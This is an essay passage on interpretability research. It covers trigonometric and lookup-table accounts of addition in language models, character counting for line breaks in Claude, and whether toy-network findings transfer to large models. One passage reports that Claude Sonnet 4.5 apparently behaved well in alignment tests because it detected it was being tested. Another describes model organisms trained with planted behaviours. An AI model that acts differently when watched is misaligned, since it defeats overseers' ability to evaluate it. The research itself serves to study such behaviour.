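Modular addition is a better toy task than ordinary addition for studying how language models add, even though it looks less like the real task. A small network trained on ordinary sums may never develop the circles. Networks trained on modular addition do, probably because taking remainders suits a circular layout.

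GPT-J and Phi-2 had waves with the same periods without extra training, when given four worked examples in the prompt. 93% of GPT-J's errors and all of GPT-4's were multiples of 10. The errors are weaker evidence than the waves, because forgetting to carry in school addition also produces errors that are multiples of 10.

### From circles to a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. They describe the vector for a number a using just nine quantities:

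a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spring, and this is a helix with four circles. Here is how adding angles would work for 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
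| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

As in the toy networks, the faster circles guard against small errors in reading the slowest one, where neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart. None of the circles can distinguish 95 from 195, so the model needs the straight part of the helix, or some other measure of size, to tell them apart.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then overwrote the new number's vector with the helix version of the original number. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. At the best layer, the full original vector raised it by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21. A nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09, so nine adjustable quantities aren't enough by themselves.

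The helix did less well on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, where it preserved less of the effect than a generic summary with the same number of dimensions. The models' representations of numbers probably have structure that the helix leaves out.

### The step nobody found

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

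Relatively few of the model's parts account for most of its performance on these sums. Twenty of the 448 attention heads recovered 84% of the effect of all of them, and 11 of the 28 MLP layers recovered 95%. The model completed 80% of the sums when the researchers kept about 1% of the neurons and set the rest to their averages. When they replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about three-quarters of its performance with the real inputs.

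They conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm from the toy networks, but they couldn't find where GPT-J multiplies the sines and cosines, the step that defines that algorithm. Finding a helix for a + b doesn't show that a model uses the clock algorithm, because any method that found the right answer and stored it in the model's usual number format would produce one. The toy networks' pizza algorithm could leave much the same evidence. Their results are strong evidence for a shared representation, but much weaker evidence for a shared algorithm.

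### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a very different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They argue that the models do arithmetic by combining many small rules rather than using a general method. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of the answer 158, and neurons with other rules raise it further.

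The researchers first found a circuit in Llama3-8B for each of the four basic operations. With everything outside the circuit set to its average activity, the circuits recovered 96% of the correct answer's score, relative to the highest score. About 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, or 1.5%, were enough for good results. This gave 3,200 neurons per operation, and 91% of them matched at least one rule on a list the researchers wrote after looking at the neurons. A match required an overlap of only about 60% or more of the relevant prompts, so a neuron could be counted as matching a rule even if its activity departed from that rule fairly often.

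Ablation gave better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the questions that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from a starting level of about 95%. Accuracy on other questions fell less. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even in copies of the model saved early in training.

When Llama3-8B got a question wrong, slightly more neurons matched the question than when it got one right, but they added less to the correct answer's score. Nikankin and colleagues had expected the mistakes to occur on questions that too few rules covered.

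### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced single sums through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to imitate its MLP layers, and mapped how the features active on a prompt influenced one another. For 36 + 59, the map shows two main paths:

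1. **Rough size.** A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That one leads to a feature for answers near 92.
2. **Last digit.** A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That one leads to a feature for answers ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, and the next closest is 85. The rough estimate therefore doesn't have to be very accurate, and Claude never needs a separate step for carrying the one. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

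The 6-and-9 feature is also active in text without a written sum. For example, Claude has to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses something like a table of last digits.

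"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" doesn't report how much of Claude's addition works this way. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The maps also take the attention patterns as given and don't explain them.

### Rotation or lookup table?

The toy account and Claude's two paths both get an exact answer by combining several partial ones, and both use the fact that last digits repeat every ten numbers. They differ in how the partial answers arise. Adding angles applies one rule to every pair of numbers, while a table needs a separate entry for each pair of last digits.

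A model can build such a table from circles without adding any angles. Take this neuron, with an invented threshold:

ReLU( cos(36°(a − 6)) + cos(36°(b − 9)) − 1.9 )

For 36 + 59, both cosines are 1 and the neuron's output is 0.1. For 37 + 59, the first cosine is 0.81, so the neuron is off. It is on only when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, which is the entry in Claude's table. A hundred neurons like this would cover every pair of last digits, and each could write its answer back onto the circle. A researcher would then find circles for a, b and a + b even though the model does no rotation.

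The tools may also influence which account researchers find. In a joint report by five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not shapes. Their example is addition, which one analysis describes with a helix and the other with lookup tables. They also note that a map of one prompt shows how a model adds two particular numbers, while the trigonometric pattern appears only when many sums are studied together. Kantamneni and Tegmark's method has the opposite bias, since they fit waves to every neuron they examine.

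A more direct test would be to remove a neuron and see which sums the model then gets wrong. The errors should mainly involve one pair of last digits if the neuron is an entry in a table, but many pairs if the model adds angles. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations somewhat favor the table, though the rules they found often covered much more than a single pair of digits.

All these results also depend on how a model's tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-J has a single token for each number up to 361, and Llama3.1-8B has one for each number up to 999. Gemma 2 uses a separate token for each digit, so it also has to combine the digits, and these experiments don't show how.

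### Where to break a line

Much of the text on the internet comes from emails, code and scanned documents with a fixed line width, where a new line begins whenever the next word won't fit. To predict these line breaks, Claude also has to count characters, because its input never states how long a line is. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025.

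The main example has a line width of 50 characters. The last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Claude starts a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

Tracking line position was much simpler in Karpathy and colleagues' cell, because its value could change by the same small amount after every character. Claude reads tokens, each of which arrives as a single number, so it needs a representation of their lengths, such as the eight letters in "aluminum". Its token vectors contain this information, with lengths from 1 to 14 arranged roughly in a circle. Claude also has no running state to update, so it must recover the count from all the tokens since the last line break.

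Counting the characters in a line is hard for an attention head because a head computes averages, and the average length of the tokens isn't the length of the line. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified head that gets around this. For example, each token since the line break might get 0.05 of the attention, with the rest going to the line break. The head copies each token's length but nothing from the line break, so its output is proportional to the length of the line so far. After tokens of 3, 5, 4 and 6 characters, the output is 0.05 × 18, or 0.9. This works for at most 20 tokens, which use up all the attention.

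Claude's real heads are cruder, and each covers part of the range. One attends to the line break for about the first four tokens, and its output during that stretch indicates a short line. After about eight tokens, it no longer attends to the line break, and its output indicates a count of around 40 characters, adjusted for whether the recent tokens are long or short. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

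### A count that bends through six dimensions

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude's activity after these layers for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. A linear formula can also read the count from this activity with an R² of 0.985. Anyone expecting to find the 2015 mechanism could easily have stopped at that result and wrongly concluded that Claude stores the count along one direction, like a cell's value.

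The curve allows neighbouring counts to be further apart without larger values. Along a straight line, 150 counts would need either very large values or spacing so tight that noise would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width, which Claude stores at the line breaks on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other before comparing them. On a single circle, the match between a count i and a width k would be

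cos(w(i + d − k))

where d is the size of the shift, in characters. With d = 5, the best match for a width of 50 is a count of 45, and for a width of 80 it is 75, so the same head can detect the approaching edge at any width.

The toy addition network scores its answers with cos(w(a + b − c)), which has the same form. Claude's version is easier to compute because d is a constant, and a fixed matrix can rotate by a constant. Waves describe the real curve nearly as well as the best possible summary of the same size, though the curve isn't a perfect set of circles. A method closely related to the rotation method therefore appears in a large model, in a task that doesn't involve written arithmetic.

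A single boundary head produces similar output with 5 and with 17 characters left. Claude uses about three at a time with different shifts, and their combined output separates the distances. Near the end of the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Given one real position where the line breaks and one where it doesn't, this boundary ranks the two correctly about 91% of the time.

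### Changing Claude's count

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by altering Claude's internal activity. When they removed the six dimensions that hold the count, Claude's predictions got much worse at line breaks but hardly changed elsewhere. In the aluminum example, replacing the average activity for 42 characters with the average for other counts was enough to change whether Claude broke the line.

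The third test involved predicting a new mistake. Some of the heads that count from the last line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list code changes. If those heads determine where a line starts, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disrupt the count. It did, and Claude no longer favoured a line break to which it had previously given a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols or separators. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to be more disruptive.

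Gurnee and colleagues still don't know how Claude determines the line width from several lines of slightly different lengths, or how it handles words that take more than one token. They found the mechanism by starting from sparse features, after their first attempts, which used linear formulas for quantities they had guessed in advance, made little progress.

### Why the task transfers without its mechanism

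Both Karpathy's LSTM and Claude learned to track line length because a line break in wrapped text is hard to predict any other way. Even a Pythia model with 70 million weights seems to have learned this. The training data is a good guide to which tasks a large model will learn, but a much weaker guide to how it will do them.

The mechanisms may differ for several reasons. The LSTM read characters, kept a running state, and had only one line width to learn in *War and Peace*. Claude has to adapt to any width, and in tests with widths from 20 to 140 characters it usually placed the breaks correctly by the third line. Training a byte-level transformer on text with many widths would help separate these causes. If it developed the same twisting curve, tokenization couldn't be the cause of the curve.

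A later study suggests that the curve also appears outside Claude. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that character counts in another language model follow a helix fairly well between 20 and 150 characters, with an R² of 0.69. From 20 to 300 characters, R² falls to 0.18, so the helix fits only the shorter lines.

The same study fine-tuned the model in two ways. Training it to follow an ideal helix raised the R² over the shorter range to 0.93 and left a line-breaking error of 7.3 characters. Training it directly on line breaking raised the R² only to 0.73 but left a smaller error of 4.6 characters, so counting well evidently depends on more than a cleaner helix.

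## Judging whether a small-model finding will hold at scale

Researchers found that copying heads exist in large models, and that Claude counts characters differently from an LSTM, only by opening the large models and looking. That takes far too much work to do for every finding, so anyone studying a small network needs a way to judge beforehand whether the result is likely to transfer. The argument for small models depends on three claims:

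- Large models can do the tasks that small networks do.
- If researchers can't explain a network with a few hundred weights, they won't be able to explain one with billions.
- Methods that succeed on small networks can be made to work on large ones.

Each claim is partly right. Researchers have studied one task in both a tiny network and a real language model, and their work helps show where the claims are weak.

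### Two heads or two dozen

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Researchers call the task of predicting that word indirect object identification, and in 2022 a group traced how GPT-2 small does it. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, describes the circuit they found as very complex for a simple behaviour. It contains more than two dozen of the model's 144 attention heads, each with 64 channels, and it leaves out the MLP layers.

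In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a network only on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence has two different names, then one of them again, then a marker, after which the network must give the other name. "John, Mary, John" should lead to "Mary", and "John, Mary, Mary" to "John". With six names, there are only 60 possible sequences (6 × 5 × 2). The network has one layer, vectors of eight numbers and no MLP, for a total of about 430 weights.

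With one attention head, the network gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it got every sequence right. One head mostly raises the scores of both names, and the other mostly raises the right name and lowers the wrong one. An even simpler rule would also work. Here it is for "John, Mary, John", with invented scores:

| | John | Mary | Any other name |
|---|---|---|---|
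| One head adds the first two names | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| The other subtracts the third name | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **+2** | **0** |

Adhikari's account of the trained network isn't quite complete. It describes the second head as attending to the third name and to whichever of the first two isn't repeated. But in a one-layer network, a name's attention score depends only on that name and its position. If the sequence starts with "John, Mary", the ratio of attention on "John" to attention on "Mary" must be the same whichever of them comes next. So the reported pattern can hold only as an average over names, and how the head handles each pair remains unexplained.

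### What single-task training removes

The biggest simplification is that the repeated name always comes third. GPT-2 has to detect that a name has occurred before, while this network can just lower the score of whatever is in that position. When Adhikari trained the network without positional information, accuracy fell to about 70%.

The network also doesn't need to distinguish names from other words or process names it has never seen. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the network would handle a new pair.

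Finally, its heads perform no other task. Adhikari suggests that this explains the difference in size, because a model trained on all kinds of text may need an overly complex circuit. This is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the two networks also differ in depth, width, vocabulary and whether they have MLPs.

There is also some evidence against it. OpenAI's weight-sparse models learned Python code in general, not one task, yet Gao reports that half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviours about as complex as this one. If the comparison is fair, GPT-2's dense weights may be as much to blame as its many tasks. But Gao studied different behaviours, in models built to be readable.

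Even the toy's mechanism depends on how its heads are arranged in layers. Adhikari also trained a network with two layers of one head each, which solved the task by passing information from the first layer to the second. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries destroyed nearly all of the network's accuracy. The network with both heads in one layer can't pass information between layers this way. Someone looking for the toy's mechanism in GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, would have to choose between the two.

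### Do large models do the same tasks?

Language models can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC argues that fully understanding networks trained only to do this is therefore "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding a language model.

But, as with line breaking, a large model may do the same task differently. A language model reads numbers as tokens and may write out its reasoning. Its method could even be easier to explain than the one in ARC's network.

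ARC can reply that its argument doesn't depend on the toy and the large model sharing mechanisms. A person who understood everything in a language model would also understand how it finds the second-largest number, so it makes sense to practise on a network that does nothing else. This is convincing if the goal is complete understanding, but someone who studies a toy to learn what is inside a large model does need the mechanisms to match.

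### Does failure on hundreds of weights predict failure on billions?

ARC thinks the field has put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models" compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. It also thinks that explaining a network with a few hundred weights probably has to become easy before anyone can fully explain a language model.

But the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Adhikari's network is almost the same size as the 432-parameter one that ARC couldn't explain, and researchers have explained a modular addition network about 500 times larger. Small networks may even be harder to explain for their size, because each neuron has to do several jobs. A large model has more neurons to divide those jobs among, so parts of it could be easier to understand.

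That may be true of some parts, but a complete explanation has to cover the difficult parts too. Nobody has shown that a large model lacks the tightly packed computation that ARC's researchers could not explain. Their failure is therefore good evidence that complete explanations of language models are still far off.

Testing whether a small model can be fully understood gives much weaker evidence about whether partial explanations are useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, gives an example of a useful partial explanation. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a direction for "this is a test" from the difference in the model's activity between two prompts. When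 they subtracted this direction from the model's activity, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

The researchers understood very little of what Claude was doing, and they didn't need to. Nanda's team cautions that the direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour and so cause what it seemed to reveal, though they doubt this happened.

### Do methods that work on small models scale?

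Some findings from small models have been useful elsewhere. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with helping researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers.

Sparse autoencoders are a more mixed case. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that they kept working when researchers moved them from a one-layer model to the largest models. But Nanda's team spent months improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, and couldn't tell how much a better score mattered. They learned more from practical tests, such as the one in which ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than autoencoders did. Autoencoders also did no better than the two-prompt method at suppressing Claude's awareness of being tested.

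A method can run on a large model and still not answer the question people have. Large models can also pose problems that toy models don't. In self-repair, for example, other parts of the model compensate for a part that researchers remove, so the ablation makes that part look less important than it is.

Stephen Casper's more basic objection is that toy problems are an easier kind of problem. When people explain a toy network, they usually guess what program it has learned and then check the guess. Guessing is easy for bracket matching because anyone who codes could write the program. But people use neural networks mainly for tasks that nobody knows how to program. On those tasks, guessing is the hard part, and practice on toy networks doesn't make it easier.

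One reply is that many toy problems in science have led to theories of real ones. Casper accepts the general point. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper said of work aimed at basic discoveries about networks, "I'll never argue that this is not useful", but put more emphasis on finding and fixing bugs. Casper complained that years of work on circuits hadn't shown a clear trend towards tools engineers would choose over the alternatives.

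Another reply is that the process can still involve people, as long as the human work needed grows much more slowly than the network. Since 2023, AI models have taken over some of the guessing. Gemini labelled about 10,000 parts of Goodfire's decomposed model, and AI agents found better ways to store random facts than those found by the researchers who set the challenge. But labelling parts is still a long way from working out an unknown algorithm.

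ARC's network is a problem for Casper's objection. A program that finds the second-largest number takes only a few lines, but that hasn't been enough to explain the trained network, so knowing the task helps less than the objection assumes. But the OpenAI researchers who traced a bracket counter in a weight-sparse model doubted that anyone could have done it without knowing its task. Casper's objection seems strongest against methods that have never worked without knowledge of the task. An easy way to test whether a method needs that knowledge is to give someone a trained toy network without telling them what it does.

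### Real models or small ones?

Nanda's team recommends starting with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then choosing a measurable task on today's models, which they call a proxy task, that shows progress towards it. A project can also start from curiosity, but then it should have a time limit, ideally two weeks, and end with a test of whatever the researchers think they have found. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the essay appeared, Nanda said the main reason for this advice is that researchers easily fool themselves.

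*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* holds toy models, GPT-2 small and models with planted behaviours to a higher standard than current models, because researchers could end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It treats reverse-engineering networks as one bet among several, to be judged by what it makes possible, and doesn't ask people to stop. Potts similarly advises against choosing only toy problems in the hope that someone else will apply the method to something important.

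A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this kind of planning leads people away from the most important science, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda's team accepts that undirected work may produce the biggest discoveries and thinks some of the field should do it. But they expect too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it most.

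Gao defends the aim of full understanding by comparing partial methods to debugging a program by printing out values, where each experiment reveals a little and the overall picture may be wrong. Full understanding is more like using a real debugger, which shows at once which assumptions were false. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models, and therefore thinks that knowing why a method works is the best way to predict when it will stop working.

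Gao thinks researchers can measure their progress in this area well enough. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests yet devised, so researchers use weaker tests and try to work up to the stricter ones. Gao accepts that weight-sparse training can't scale to the largest models by itself, but hopes that researchers would learn from a readable GPT-1 how to build a readable GPT-2.

A reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replied that a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up details only when a question comes up doesn't fully solve this, because to be certain of an answer you must rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change it. This objection is hard to answer, and Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. But an explanation can be very useful without being certain.

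Nanda and Gao both want results that could have come out wrong, though the titles of their essays suggest less agreement. A small-model project is weak by either standard if its researchers can't name such a result.

### The same behaviour can be easy or hard to find

Researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are language models trained to have a particular odd behaviour. The tool passes if it reveals the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the result depends on how the model was trained to have the behaviour.

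The researchers trained 61 models with about a billion weights each. Some were trained to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, some to favour Italian food, and some to mention submarines whenever the conversation was about the military. The researchers trained each behaviour in seven ways. Six added training at the end, using example conversations, documents or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh changed the data in one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a real model might develop an unwanted behaviour.

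A stronger behaviour is easier to find, so they adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the version with altered original data. They also checked how often the behaviour appeared when it shouldn't, which was in only 0.14% of responses on average.

The tools' success still varied widely. Altering the original training data often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. No other method consistently produced models that were easy or hard to interpret, and the methods' ranking changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which should make a behaviour harder to find, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using one tool, success clearly fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four.

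The researchers then trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of models that already had the behaviour. A tool that answers questions about a model's activity identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in their students. For students of models trained on pairs of answers, the figure was 5.6%. The researchers suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training data leaves a trace, which students lack because they learn from ordinary-looking answers.

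Random variation doesn't seem to be the reason, because models trained on the same data in three different orders gave similar results. However, the researchers tried this only with the cake facts, which were hard to find anyway.

All these models are about the same size, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of scale. But it shows that two models can behave alike and still differ greatly in how readable they are. A method that succeeds on a toy network may also depend on the particular recipe used to train that network.

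### Changing one thing at a time

Ziming Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, recommends building a path between the toy and the real model. The network and the data can each be simple or complex, and Liu counts anything as a toy unless both are complex. If the toy and the real model behave differently, the behavior must change somewhere along the path, either suddenly or gradually, and finding where it changes shows what the difference depends on.

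Liu advises changing one feature at a time, starting from either the small model or the large one. One student saw an odd effect in an image-generating network and reproduced it in a tiny network with two-dimensional data, but couldn't tell whether the cause was the same. Liu suggested keeping the large network and cutting its data down to ten images, one for each kind of object.

For the indirect-object task, the path from Adhikari's network to GPT-2 small could look like this:

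| Feature | In the toy | Steps along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Six names in fixed places | 100 names; names in varying places; English sentences mixed with other text |
| Depth | 1 layer | 2, 4 and 12 layers |
| Width | Vectors of 8 numbers | 32, 128 and 768 |
| Tokenization | One token per name | Some names split in two; all names split; single bytes |

Changing one feature at a time takes 13 settings, or 65 training runs with five random seeds per setting. Trying every combination would take 1,280 runs. The smaller plan misses effects that appear only when two features change together, and it isn't always possible. For instance, a network with vectors of eight numbers can't learn much English, so the width has to increase before the text gets harder.

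It is therefore also worth training a network the size of GPT-2 small on the symbolic names alone. If it also needs only a few heads, the data probably explains most of the difference. If it uses dozens, size matters even without other tasks. A researcher could test Adhikari's explanation directly by keeping the network fixed and reducing the task's share of the training text from 100% to 1%.

The researcher has to count heads in the same way at every step. The circuits for GPT-2 small and the weight-sparse models came from different tests. Gao and colleagues averaged over all the training text, which is stricter than averaging over prompts for one task.

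### A prediction and a control

Before examining the large model, the researcher should write down a prediction about it based on the small one, including what result would count as a failure. The prediction should be about what the large model does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises against predictions that use only interpretability terms, such as that a certain feature will matter.

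Suppose the toy suggests that a model raises the score of every name it has read and lowers the score of the latest one. A rival theory is that it lowers the score of any name that has occurred twice. The theories make different predictions for this text: "John and Mary were late because John had lost the map. Mary sent a message to". The first predicts a preference for John, because Mary is the latest name, and the second predicts no preference, because both names have occurred twice.

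A correct answer wouldn't show that the model works as predicted, because the model could reach it another way. The written prediction should therefore include the effect of an intervention. For example, the prediction could be that replacing the outputs of the three heads that most lower the latest name's score with each head's average output will cut John's lead over Mary by at least half on 200 new sentences of this kind.

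As a control, the researcher should replace three random heads from the same layers, which should have much less effect. If the method searches for a circuit, the researcher should also run it on a network with random weights, since such searches can find a "bigram" circuit even there. As another control, Szablewski and colleagues scored models with one planted behaviour as if they had a different one, which showed how high a score could get by chance. Many of the scores from one of their tools were no higher than that.

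It also helps to try the simplest method first. If a probe or a change to the prompt predicts the model's behaviour as well as the mechanism found in the toy network does, that mechanism may be correct but doesn't yet add anything.

Some warning signs are visible before anyone opens a large model. A finding is more likely to be an artefact of the toy if:

- **The data always offers a shortcut.** In Adhikari's sequences, the name to avoid is always in third place.
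- **The network has seen every possible input.** It may then have a separate trick for each case instead of a rule.
- **A small change gives a different mechanism.** This could be a new random seed, or the same two heads in two layers instead of one.
- **The method needs the answer in advance.** Someone who doesn't know the task should be able to get at least part of the way.
- **It works with only one way of training.** A second network with the same behaviour but different training data is a cheap check.
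- **The mechanism disappears at the first step along the path.** If 100 names are enough to break it, there is little reason to look for it in GPT-2.
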